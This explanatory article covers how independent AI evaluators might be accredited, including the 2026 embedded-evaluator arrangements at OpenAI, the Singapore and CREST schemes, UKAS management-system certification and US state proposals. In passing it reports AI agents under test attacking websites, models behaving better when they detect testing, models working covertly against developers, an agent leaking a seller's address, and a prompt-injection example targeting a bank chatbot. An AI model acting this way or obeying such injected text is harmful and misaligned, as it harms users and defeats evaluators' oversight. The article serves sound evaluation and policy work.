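# Accreditation of Independent AI Evaluators by a Coordinating Body

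## Independent AI evaluators and the bodies that would vouch for them

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test or assess an AI system, or its developer's practices, and are neither the developer nor the user. Companies cite evaluators' reports when they release new models, and lawmakers and customers increasingly want to rely on them. Accreditation is one proposed way to decide which evaluators deserve to be relied on. A coordinating body examines an evaluator against a standard, publicly vouches for its competence, and withdraws its recognition if the evaluator falls short. Medical laboratories already work under schemes of this kind, but those for AI evaluators are new and usually have no legal force.

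### What evaluators do, and why outsiders struggle to judge it

In a typical evaluation, researchers give an AI system questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, some tests measure what a system can do in a dangerous field such as hacking or biology, while others check for bad behaviour such as lying. Some evaluators examine the developer's safety procedures instead of the model. The developer may then add safeguards, fix any faults found or postpone the release.

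The field is small. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists only six publicly known outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks as of September 2023. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes laws on outside checks of AI companies, told NPR in 2026 that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some are specialist research groups, such as the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit SecureBio, which tests what models know about biology, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that work covertly against their developers. Scale AI sells testing, and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells assurance of AI systems. The consultancy Accenture has worked as an evaluator for the AI company Anthropic since September 2026.

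When an evaluator reports finding no sign that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, either the model lacks the ability or the evaluator did not search hard enough, and the report may read the same in both cases. To tell which is true, a reader needs some knowledge of machine learning and needs to know how long the evaluator had, which version of the model it tested and how it prompted the model. AI evaluation is close to what economists call a credence good, a service whose quality the buyer cannot verify even after paying for it.

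The conditions behind an evaluation report can matter a great deal. Before OpenAI released its Astra model, it agreed to give SecureBio five business days for its evaluation, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions for evaluations, gives 20 business days as the minimum an independent evaluation often needs. Readers know about the gap because SecureBio published it, but such disclosure is patchy. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1, told NPR that transparency in the field is "quite poor overall right now".

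In a similar case, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated a security incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, spending six days on site in all. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged in their report that the agents have much worse judgment than human researchers.

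Even experts with full notes would be unsure about some of this. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific setting tested. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Accreditation could in principle help a client who does not know whether an evaluator is any good, but it helps much less when nobody yet knows how to run the test.

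### The autumn of 2026

During 2026 the quality of evaluators became a political question. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* counts this among a series of attacks on business and government websites by AI agents under test. Anthropic then promised to embed outside evaluators, whose staff would work inside the company. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise and spoke of "employee-like access". When Anthropic named Accenture as its embedded evaluator a few days later, neither company's press release addressed Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses.

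On 18 September the forum published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed by then, among them the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and Jefferson Public Radio later put the number above 200. The signatories asked for five things:

- evaluators who are independent of the company and keep full editorial control;
- several evaluators in each company, with different expertise and freedom to disagree in public;
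- openness about methods, findings, access and the terms of the work;
- protection from retaliation, including funding that survives an unflattering finding;
- access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff.

They also wanted conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and offered AEF-1 as one example of how to write them down.

Eleven days later the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman and would gain from a rule that favours accredited firms, but OpenAI's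 next step showed that the gap is real. Meanwhile California passed laws on standards for evaluators and a registry of them, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site, reviewing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will study alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), a narrower scope than it proposed in October. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, and ITPro's *OpenAI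 pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Critics thought OpenAI had retreated from the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo did win some protection in the terms that the blogger thezvi quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions.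 He thought the partners were credible but the pledge was unmet, which seems a fair reading of the published terms.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist and that it hopes to help establish best practice. The first point is accurate, whether or not it is a good excuse. Each of the four evaluators negotiated its own terms with the company it was about to assess, and no outside body had set minimum terms.

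### Accreditation, certification, registration, designation, licence

Writers on AI policy use terms such as "accreditation" and "certification" loosely, so an example may help. A bank wants a customer-service chatbot and hires a testing firm to evaluate it. An accreditor has already examined the firm's staff, methods and handling of conflicts of interest, and has recognised it as competent to do a stated kind of work, such as testing whether chatbots leak personal data. That recognition is accreditation, and the stated kind of work is its scope. The firm then tests the chatbot and writes a report. If it also declares that the chatbot meets a published standard, that declaration is certification. The bank learns about the chatbot from the report and trusts the firm because of its accreditation.

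The accreditor in this example has never seen the chatbot, so a bank would be wrong to read the accreditor's logo as approval of the product. It would also be wrong to rely on the firm's accreditation to test for data leaks if its worry is bad financial advice. Certification, unlike accreditation, applies to products, systems, processes or people. A current example is AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Its owner and the American accountants' institute offer it jointly with a conventional audit of a company's controls, and the testers repeat the technical tests every quarter.

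The other three words describe acts of a public authority. Registration puts the testing firm on an official list and may require only an address and a fee. Designation means that the authority accepts the firm's work for a stated purpose, for instance as evidence that the chatbot's developer has complied with a law. A licence is permission the firm must have to sell the test lawfully. Voluntary accreditation, by contrast, still allows an unaccredited rival to sell the bank the same test.

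Official usage does not always follow these distinctions. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the UK communications regulator, uses "accreditation" both for checking a product or provider against criteria and for checking the competence and impartiality of those who do the checking. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require some online services to use "accredited" technology, meaning technology that Ofcom, or someone it approves, has found accurate enough at detecting terrorist or child abuse material. In the vocabulary above, that is certification, because a product is being assessed.

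### Who checks the accreditors

Accreditation is useful only if the accreditor is competent too. The established standard for accreditors is ISO/IEC 17011, published by the two main international standards organisations. It covers the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of bodies that accredit testers, inspectors, certifiers and similar organisations (SIST 2018, the Slovenian edition). According to Cyber AB's *ISO/IEC 17011*, these bodies are independent of the firms they assess, normally distribute no profits, and reassess those firms regularly.

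National accreditation bodies have no higher accreditor and instead evaluate one another. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17011* notes that the standard can support this practice at regional and international level. Bodies that pass join an arrangement under which members accept each other's accreditations. Britain's accreditor, UKAS, describes the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran such arrangements, ILAC mainly for laboratories and IAF mainly for certifiers. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a single body of that name has done the work of both since 1 January 2026. *Why Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated matters* (2026), from Australia's accreditor, NATA, describes one recognition arrangement in place of the earlier two. Regional groups form a middle tier, and the Asia-Pacific group, APAC, announced the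 change in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC*. National bodies such as UKAS and Singapore's SAC deal directly with firms.

For the testing firm in the example, the full chain would run from the international arrangement to a national accreditor, then to the firm, and then to the chatbot and the bank. Two things limit what the bank can conclude from this chain. First, the global body's published remit lists laboratories, certification bodies, inspection bodies and several other types, including biobanks, but not AI evaluators, so an evaluator would have to enter as one of the existing types. Second, ISO/IEC 17011 covers how an accreditor conducts itself. A well-run accreditor can correctly find that a firm applies its method competently and without bias even if the method is poor.

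A coordinating body for AI evaluators does not have to join this system. It could write its own standard and examine evaluators itself without undergoing peer evaluation, and a client who saw the word "accredited" could not quickly tell. Schemes for AI testing firms already exist in Singapore and at CREST, a membership body for security testers, so it already matters which accreditation chain a mark belongs to.

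### Hard cases

Membership is what people most often mistake for accreditation. The AI Evaluator Forum has members and a standard, and a client might well take a place on its membership list as a seal of quality. Membership would amount to accreditation only if someone with the power to refuse applicants had examined their competence against a standard, for a stated scope. Adopting the Forum's standard, AEF-1, does not amount to accreditation either. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes AEF-1 as a test of whether a specific evaluation met minimum conditions of access, resources, autonomy and transparency. The evaluator fills in the disclosure itself, which is useful to a careful reader but does not mean that another body has vouched for the organisation.

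In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published on 3 December, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through donors and through staff who move between the two. He also found gaps in AEF-1's conflict rules. For example, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. His main example is hypothetical, and the gaps do not prove that anyone has exploited them. Still, his objection is strongest against treating the membership list as a guarantee of independence, which neither the list nor the disclosure form can provide.

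An award is easier to distinguish from accreditation. A jury that names the best AI tester of the year judges past work, usually by comparing entrants, and has no continuing duty to check the winner. PUBLIC's researchers found that most accreditation schemes require periodic renewal, whereas the winner of an award keeps it regardless of their later work.

Another type is the developer's "approved evaluator", which OpenAI's four assessors come close to being. OpenAI may have examined their competence more closely than any accreditor would. But OpenAI is also the company under assessment, and it chose the assessors, limited what they see and published no standard that another evaluator could try to meet. Selection of this kind is procurement, though it would begin to resemble accreditation if a body with no stake in the result chose the evaluators on published criteria and a client other than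 OpenAI could rely on the outcome.

### From an international consortium to public accreditation

The idea of accrediting AI evaluators predates the events of 2026. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and evaluators that would set standards, advise regulators and verify evaluators' abilities. They used "certify" and "accredit" interchangeably, though they mostly described accreditation.

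They worried about a race to the bottom. In their example, every AI system must pass an evaluation by an accredited organisation before release, and developers choose which one. A lenient evaluator gives the developer the same permission as a strict one with less trouble, so it wins the business, and in time the worst organisations dominate the market. Accreditation alone does not prevent this, since every evaluator in the example already has it. They therefore proposed further measures. The consortium would assign evaluations instead of letting developers choose, accredit evaluators separately for each type of risk, and offer only a limited number of places, so that evaluators had to compete on rigour to hold one. It might also fix prices. They considered keeping evaluators anonymous to developers too, but doubted that this would work in a field where people know each other.

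They also conceded that, however strict the accreditation process, it would be hard to ensure that every evaluator was really trying to find dangers that nobody has listed yet. This exploratory work is the most valuable kind on a new model, and the difficulty of ensuring it remains.

By 2025 the proposal had become lighter. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford paper by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, discusses who should design the tests and lists accreditation by public bodies among a dozen measures for building a market of evaluators. A public body would publish how to become accredited, review an evaluator's internal governance and ask for proof that the evaluator follows certain standards. It might also negotiate with AI companies for access on the evaluators' behalf, so that evaluators depend less on the companies' goodwill.

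The two papers disagree about whether to limit the number of accredited evaluators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted a limit so that evaluators would have something to lose. Thurnherr and colleagues wanted official endorsement without shrinking the field, because they thought a larger and more varied market would be more robust. With only a few dozen evaluators, a cap could leave new models waiting for someone qualified to test them. Having no cap avoids that, but then the value of accreditation depends on the accreditor's readiness to refuse and expel evaluators.

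Proposals have multiplied since then. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, lists audits of particular uses, licensed verifiers, a single testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators embedded in companies. It warns that a badly built scheme could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

### The argument for voluntary accreditation

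The case for voluntary accreditation rests on four premises and a conclusion.

1. The standard captures what makes an evaluation good.
2. The body can tell who meets the standard.
3. Evaluators gain enough from the mark to join and to keep to the standard.
4. The body will withdraw the mark from those who fail.

Therefore accredited evaluators deliver consistent quality.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but authors at the Center for Democracy and Technology think the audits' scope is too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, so auditors could meet such a requirement and accomplish little. If the body cannot tell good evaluators from bad, the mark goes to whoever writes the best application. If the mark brings no gain, strong evaluators stay away. This risk deserves some weight because OpenAI chose its four assessors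 when no recognised mark for embedded evaluation existed. If the body never expels anyone, members have little reason to keep up the standard.

If each of the four premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all four hold would be about 41 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the premises are surely not independent. A demanding standard makes the quality claim more believable but also makes joining harder. A body that expels members readily makes its mark more valuable to those who stay, but it may deter the applicants a young scheme needs.

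Members that all meet a minimum standard may still differ widely above it, so "consistent quality" has to mean either that every member reliably meets the minimum or that different evaluators get similar results on the same system. The second is a much stronger claim. Even meeting the minimum depends on resources outside the evaluator's control. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation partly by the ability to run and repeat tests. In the African projects they examined, evaluators who designed the tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and model access behind them never reached more than partial independence.

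SecureBio's work on Astra raises the same difficulty. Its staff and methods would have been the same whether it had four days or twenty, so an accreditor that vouched for them would not have been vouching for the time allowed. A standard could require members to refuse such terms, or to publish them as SecureBio did. Whether developers then offered better terms would depend on how many of the evaluators they wanted to hire were accredited and followed the rule.

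## Voluntary accreditation schemes for AI testing firms

Two organisations now run voluntary accreditation schemes for firms that test AI systems. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation accredits testers of generative AI applications. CREST, a membership body for security testers, accredits firms that look for security weaknesses in AI systems. Both schemes opened in the second half of 2026, so they have very short track records. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS have also moved into AI, but they accredit firms that audit how companies manage their AI, and these auditors need not test models.

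METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that study new models before release would not fit well into any of these schemes, for different reasons in each case.

### Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme

Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Digital Development and Information, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme (AI TAP) on 18 May 2026. Firms join voluntarily, but the accreditor, AI Verify Foundation, is a not-for-profit subsidiary of a government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) describes the programme as a successor to the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a trial that has tested 30 AI applications from 14 sectors since February 2025. The sandbox was meant to turn emerging practice into norms about what to test and how.

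The foundation acted because nobody had clearly defined a qualified AI testing firm, which made capable ones hard to find. Alex Leung, co-founder of the testing firm Vulcan, said in The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) that many testers may simply run public benchmark questions or generic jailbreak prompts (inputs written to make a model break its own safety rules) against a client's system. He considered this a useful start but not enough, because proper testing has to fit the particular application, its connected tools, its data flows and the threats it faces. Vulcan later gained accreditation, so Leung had an interest in a standard that testers using generic methods would fail.

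The programme is open to companies that sell the testing of generative AI applications as a service. A company that sells only a testing tool does not qualify. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five things that the foundation assesses:

- technical competence, by checking the specific testing services the firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*;
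- good standing, meaning a relevant track record and a commitment to do business in Singapore;
- finances, meaning that the firm can sustain itself;
- operations, meaning that it has the readiness and capacity to do the work;
- business scope, meaning that what the firm says it does matches what it can actually do.

A careful purchasing department checks any supplier's good standing, finances and operations. These checks protect a bank from hiring a tester that goes out of business mid-job, but a firm could pass all three and still test badly. They could also exclude good evaluators. A non-profit research group that relies on grants might struggle to pass the financial check, and one with no plans to work in Singapore could not meet the good-standing requirement, however skilled its staff.

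The technical criterion therefore matters most. The Starter Kit, which IMDA published in January 2026, sets out five key risks in large language models (the text-generating models behind most chatbots), the tests to run for each, and how to analyse and interpret the results. Because the kit is public, a client can ask a tester how its plan compares with it. But the foundation checks only the services that the firm says it offers. Ng Cher Pong, IMDA's chief executive, said at the launch that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026).

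The foundation had planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of August, its website was still inviting expressions of interest while the foundation refined the scope with industry. IMDA announced the launch on 14 October, two weeks after the quarter ended, and named AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan as the first five accredited firms. The foundation must have assessed them before the announcement, so some of the work probably took place in the third quarter.

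All five were among the seven firms that The Straits Times had named in May as showing early interest. The other two, Advai and Ernst & Young, were not in the first group but may never have applied. AsiaOne gives no figure for applicants or refusals, so nobody outside the foundation can tell how hard it was to pass. Ng encouraged more experienced testing firms to apply.

On the day of the launch, IMDA introduced a second guide, for testing AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Its four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Under the guide, testers should examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as its final output. In one of Ng's examples, an agent handling an online marketplace sale gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge.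 A tester who checked only whether the sale went through would have missed this.

Since the guide and the first accreditations appeared together, the five firms' accreditation may not cover agents, though it might be extended to them later. Accreditation lasts 12 months, after which a firm must apply for renewal, and the foundation can use renewal to introduce changes to its standards. The first five firms will be due for renewal around October 2027.

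The foundation charges no application or accreditation fees, and says it wants to keep the barrier low for capable firms. It therefore earns nothing extra by approving a weak applicant, but it may have other reasons to be lenient. It wants to build a "pipeline" of testers, who are scarce, and it offers accredited firms introductions to possible customers. Refusing many applicants would slow the growth of that pipeline.

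The foundation is frank about what its recognition means. An accredited firm has shown that it can carry out assessments within a documented scope, with clear evidence for its findings. The foundation does not guarantee that any AI system the firm has tested is safe, and it lists several things that fall outside the assessment:

- emergent risks, meaning risks that appear only later or in use;
- differences between the tested system and the system as deployed;
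- risks that arise from connecting the system to other suppliers' systems;
- changes and updates made after the test.

The buyer must still decide which risks to accept and what further precautions to take. For a bank with a customer-service chatbot, these exclusions cover a lot. If an accredited firm tests the chatbot in March and the bank connects it to another company's payments system in April, the most dangerous new behaviour would probably come from that connection, which the March report would not cover. Leung's description of proper testing included connected tools and data flows, so a good firm may well examine such links if a client asks, but the client would be relying on the firm's own reputation for that work rather than its accreditation.

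In late August, the foundation's description of the programme mentioned renewal but gave no procedure for complaints, suspension or withdrawal during the 12 months, so the only apparent penalty for poor work was a refusal to renew.

### CREST's module for testers who use AI

CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity companies around the world. Much of its work concerns penetration testing, in which a client pays a firm to attack the client's computer systems and report how it got in. In July 2026 CREST launched an accreditation called "AI-Enabled Penetration Testing", which covers how penetration testers use AI in their own work. In August it launched another, "Security Testing of AI", which covers whether a firm can test AI systems.

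Simpson (2026) announces CREST's July launch of two additions to its standards. Domain 7 of the general requirements for companies covers how a firm governs and oversees its use of AI, and how open it is about that use. Annex B of the penetration testing standard covers the use of AI in tests and is meant to ensure that AI supports professional judgement. CREST's research found that 69 per cent of penetration testing providers already used AI and that 85 per cent expected clients to demand more openness about it.

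Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that the module is optional and leaves ordinary membership unchanged. More than 50 members had already begun the process at the launch, and Nick Benson, CREST's chief executive, expected the first accreditation within a month. On 3 September Infosecurity Magazine named the first ten firms: Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. Ten approvals in just over five weeks is quick, but CREST may have had little new to examine for each firm because it was adding a module to an accreditation it already ran.

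The ten approvals are no evidence that a firm can test AI. The July module covers whether a firm controls its AI tools properly and is open with clients about using them. A firm that uses an AI tool to look for security holes in a hospital's booking website, which is ordinary software, could meet every requirement without ever having tested a chatbot. Clients will probably have more chances to misread such approvals, because CREST also plans requirements for the use of AI in security operations, incident response and threat intelligence.

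### CREST's accreditation for firms that test AI systems

CREST launched Security Testing of AI on 25 August. It applies to firms that test systems built on generative AI and large language models, and Simpson describes its requirements as "technology-agnostic", meaning that they do not depend on a particular kind of product. According to Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, CREST assesses:

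- the firm's technical expertise and the competence of its individual testers;
- its testing methods, its tools and its process for identifying risks specific to AI;
- its governance and quality controls;
- the evidence it uses to support its conclusions.

The last of these is valuable because a client usually sees only the conclusions. Benson said that offering to test AI systems is different from being able to do it effectively, and that members had asked for the standard because their clients wanted to know more about their credentials.

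The standard covers the whole system around a model: the application, its instructions, the data it retrieves, its memory, its tools and plugins, and any other systems that its outputs affect. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* lists prompt injection among the weaknesses that conventional penetration testers may never have encountered. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system will read. For example, a customer might upload a document with a line telling a bank's chatbot to email them another customer's account details. A test of the model alone could miss the danger, because the harm depends on the chatbot's access to accounts and email.

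In this respect CREST's scope is wider than Singapore's, which leaves out the risks of connecting to other suppliers' systems. But it is narrower in that it focuses on security, and a chatbot might resist every attack and still give customers bad financial advice. Singapore's programme covers safety and reliability, so the bank might want a firm with both accreditations, or two firms with one each.

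An applicant must already hold CREST's Penetration Testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. Firms that are not yet CREST members can also apply. The penetration testing requirement is a sensible baseline for a security company, but it would deter a biology specialist such as SecureBio, which would have to qualify outside its own field.

CREST uses one general process for its accreditations, which predates the AI ones. CREST's *Membership FAQs* and CREST's *Accreditation overview* describe the main steps:

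1. The firm compares itself with the standard, signs a confidentiality agreement and pays a non-refundable application fee.
2. It submits evidence. This includes proof of insurance, a sample contract, its rules for contractors, its quality and information security procedures, and its policies on complaints and conflicts of interest. A separate form for each accreditation covers its testing methods.
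3. CREST's accreditation team reviews the application within six weeks. CREST reserves the right to audit the firm on site.
4. If the application falls short, the firm can resubmit it once at no extra charge, within 90 days of receiving feedback.
5. A rejected applicant can appeal. CREST selects a committee for the case and agrees its members with the applicant before they hear any details.
6. After approval and payment, CREST lists the firm on its website and provides badges and certificates.

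Membership lasts 12 months. To renew it, a firm pays its subscription and confirms that it still complies, and CREST reassesses members periodically.

CREST accreditation is mainly a review of documents. Applicants choose which evidence to send, and the examples on CREST's forms are only suggestions. CREST does ask for evidence of how a firm works in practice, but a firm will naturally send its best report, which may not reflect its usual work. The general process does not require applicants to attack a prepared system with known flaws, a test that would be harder to pass with paperwork alone. It also does not require individual testers to hold professional qualifications, although some CREST schemes do. A firm may use contractors who agree in writing to follow its approved methods.

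CREST's *Annual membership options and fee structures* lists an application fee of £500 for the AI testing supplement, which is all a firm pays for it if it already holds the Penetration Testing accreditation. A newcomer with annual revenue below £1 million would also pay £1,500 to apply for the Penetration Testing accreditation, a £1,500 joining fee and at least £7,500 for a year's subscription. Its first year would therefore cost £11,000 before tax, if the cheapest subscription covers both accreditations. On the same basis, a firm with the highest joining fee and the most expensive listed subscription would pay £53,500. Small firms in lower-income countries can get a 50 per cent discount.

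CREST keeps the small newcomer's £2,000 in application fees whatever it decides, but collects the other £9,000 only after approving the firm. This gives it a financial reason to approve applicants, which AI Verify Foundation does not have. CREST has less incentive to approve existing members, who each pay only £500 for the supplement. Approving poor firms would also make the badge less useful to the firms that already pay for it.

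Benson told Infosecurity Magazine that the July module comes under CREST's existing complaints and discipline processes, which allow it to act against members. The August accreditation supplements the same Penetration Testing standard, so those processes presumably apply to it too, though it is unclear how readily CREST uses them.

No firm held the August accreditation when it opened. Tim Reed, technical director of CREST member Sentrium Security, said his company intended to apply.

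### The national route, which accredits auditors

UKAS and other national accreditation bodies belong to an international system in which accreditors evaluate one another, so their recognition has the strongest backing available. Their current AI work concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its development or use of AI. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate if the system meets the standard.

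UKAS accredits the certification bodies by assessing them against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A newer standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds requirements for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, helped draft it.

In September 2025 UKAS reported that seven certification bodies were close to finishing the process: Alcumus ISOQAR, BSI, Intertek, LRQA, NQA, Schellman and TÜV UK. Another twelve had applications in progress. UKAS had set up a technical committee to define good certification and hired outside specialists. It was also conducting witnessed assessments, in which its assessors watch a certifier's auditors at work, in Britain, the United States, China and India. These check performance more directly than CREST's review of documents. UKAS linked the project to the British government's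 plan for a market in AI assurance, published the same month.

BSI, the British standards company, announced in November 2025 that it was the first certification body with UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025). It already had accreditation from RvA, the Dutch national accreditation body.

According to UKAS's *gain accreditation*, an accredited certifier has a first surveillance visit after six months, surveillance every year and a full reassessment every fourth year. The assessment manager recommends accreditation, but an independent decision-maker within UKAS makes the decision. UKAS then publishes a schedule of what the accreditation covers, so clients can check whether it includes the service they want to buy.

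An ISO/IEC 42001 audit does not establish whether a model is safe. Suppose the company supplying a bank's chatbot has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a certifier accredited by UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body. The auditors will have looked at how the supplier assesses risks, who is responsible for them and whether it follows its own procedures. If those procedures require testing each new version for data leaks, the auditors can ask for the records, but they don't have to run the test themselves and may not know how. UKAS has accredited the certifier to audit management systems.

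BSI certifies companies' management systems and tests their AI applications as separate services. On 14 October 2026 it launched a service that tests applications built on large language models for qualities such as correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. Customers have reason to buy both, because certifying a company's management system does not establish how well its chatbot performs. BSI gained its UKAS accreditation for certification almost a year before it launched the testing service, so a client should not assume that the accreditation covers the testing.

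Management certification can still be useful, because a supplier that keeps good records and makes someone responsible for each risk is probably more likely to catch a problem. But an organisation can have an orderly process for managing the wrong risks, an objection that people who write the standards have also raised.

### A standard for product schemes

The objection appears in the notes to ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes*, a June 2024 draft that became the project for ISO/IEC 42007. The draft is for people who design schemes for assessing AI systems themselves. Certifying an AI system as a product would come under ISO/IEC 17065, the general standard for product certifiers, rather than ISO/IEC 17021-1.

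Some commenters on the draft thought that certifying both the product and the management system behind it was the best basis for trust. Others replied that product schemes often assess management systems already, so a new label for the combination would confuse the market. A third group wanted to concentrate on the AI system and not rely on management systems at all, because an organisation sets its own objectives and does its own risk assessment, which may fall short of what other people would accept.

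This last view seems right when the question is whether a particular system is safe to use. But the commenters who wanted both certificates have a point, because a product certificate covers the system that the certifier examined, while a management system should help the developer handle the next version responsibly.

Product certification would bring the accreditation chain much closer to the work of AI testers, since somebody would have to measure the system's properties. The draft lists 25 candidate properties, including accuracy, robustness, security and truthfulness. Some commenters thought assessing them all would be nearly impossible, and the drafters answered that each scheme would choose a few. The drafters also expected to drop any property that nobody could describe in measurable terms, because a certifier would have nothing to check it against.

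That rule makes sense for certification, but it would leave out the most worrying risks. For example, nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model works covertly against its developer. A certified system could meet every requirement of a scheme that doesn't cover this risk.

DAkkS expects ISO/IEC 42007 to be published in late 2027. The standard will give guidance rather than binding requirements, so someone will still have to write a scheme for a particular kind of AI system, and certifiers will have to seek accreditation for that scheme.

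### The schemes compared

The fees below exclude tax.

| | AI Tester Accreditation Programme | CREST: AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | CREST: Security Testing of AI | UKAS: certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who runs it** | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | CREST | CREST | UKAS in Britain; other national bodies run their own |
| **What it covers** | Ability to run stated kinds of test on generative AI applications | A penetration tester's own use of AI | Ability to find security weaknesses in AI systems | Ability to audit and certify AI management systems |
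| **Standard** | Five criteria, with IMDA's Starter Kit as a technical guideline | Domain 7 of the company requirements and Annex B of the penetration testing standard | Security Testing of AI, on top of the penetration testing standard | ISO/IEC 17021-1, which ISO/IEC 42006 supplements for AI |
| **Check** | Technical, operational and financial evaluation | Review of evidence; CREST may audit on site | Review of evidence; CREST may audit on site | Assessment that includes watching auditors at work |
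| **Fee** | None | £500 to apply, plus the cost of CREST membership and Penetration Testing accreditation | £500 to apply, plus the cost of CREST membership and Penetration Testing accreditation | Varies with the work involved |
| **Validity** | 12 months | 12 months, with annual renewal | 12 months, with annual renewal | Annual surveillance, with full reassessment every fourth year |
| **Sanction** | Refusal to renew | CREST's complaints and discipline processes | Presumably the same processes | UKAS can decline to confirm the accreditation after surveillance |
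| **Number accredited** | Five (October 2026) | Ten (September 2026) | None at launch (August 2026) | BSI was the first, in November 2025; 18 other bodies had applications in progress that September |

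## State designation and registration of evaluators

Several American states have tried an approach between a private mark, such as CREST's, and a compulsory licence. The state recognises evaluators, but AI companies are free to hire an unrecognised one or none at all. American bills usually call the recognised evaluators independent verification organisations (IVOs).

### Fathom's proposal

Fathom, the non-profit that Andrew Freedman runs, has campaigned for IVOs in several states. In its model, the government sets safety outcomes, approved private experts set technical criteria and check AI products against them, and companies choose whether to take part. A company that passes earns a seal and some help in court if someone later sues it. Fathom presents this as an alternative to both "command and control" regulation and industry self-regulation, and compares IVOs to financial auditors and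 product safety certifiers.

Suppose a state decides that a bank's chatbot must not reveal one customer's data to another. An IVO would choose which attacks to try and how many leaks count as a failure, and the chatbot's supplier would decide whether to pay for verification. There are good reasons to leave the testing to specialists. If hackers found a new way to extract data, the IVO could add it to its tests within days, whereas a legislature might need a year to amend a law. Governments also employ few people who could write such tests.

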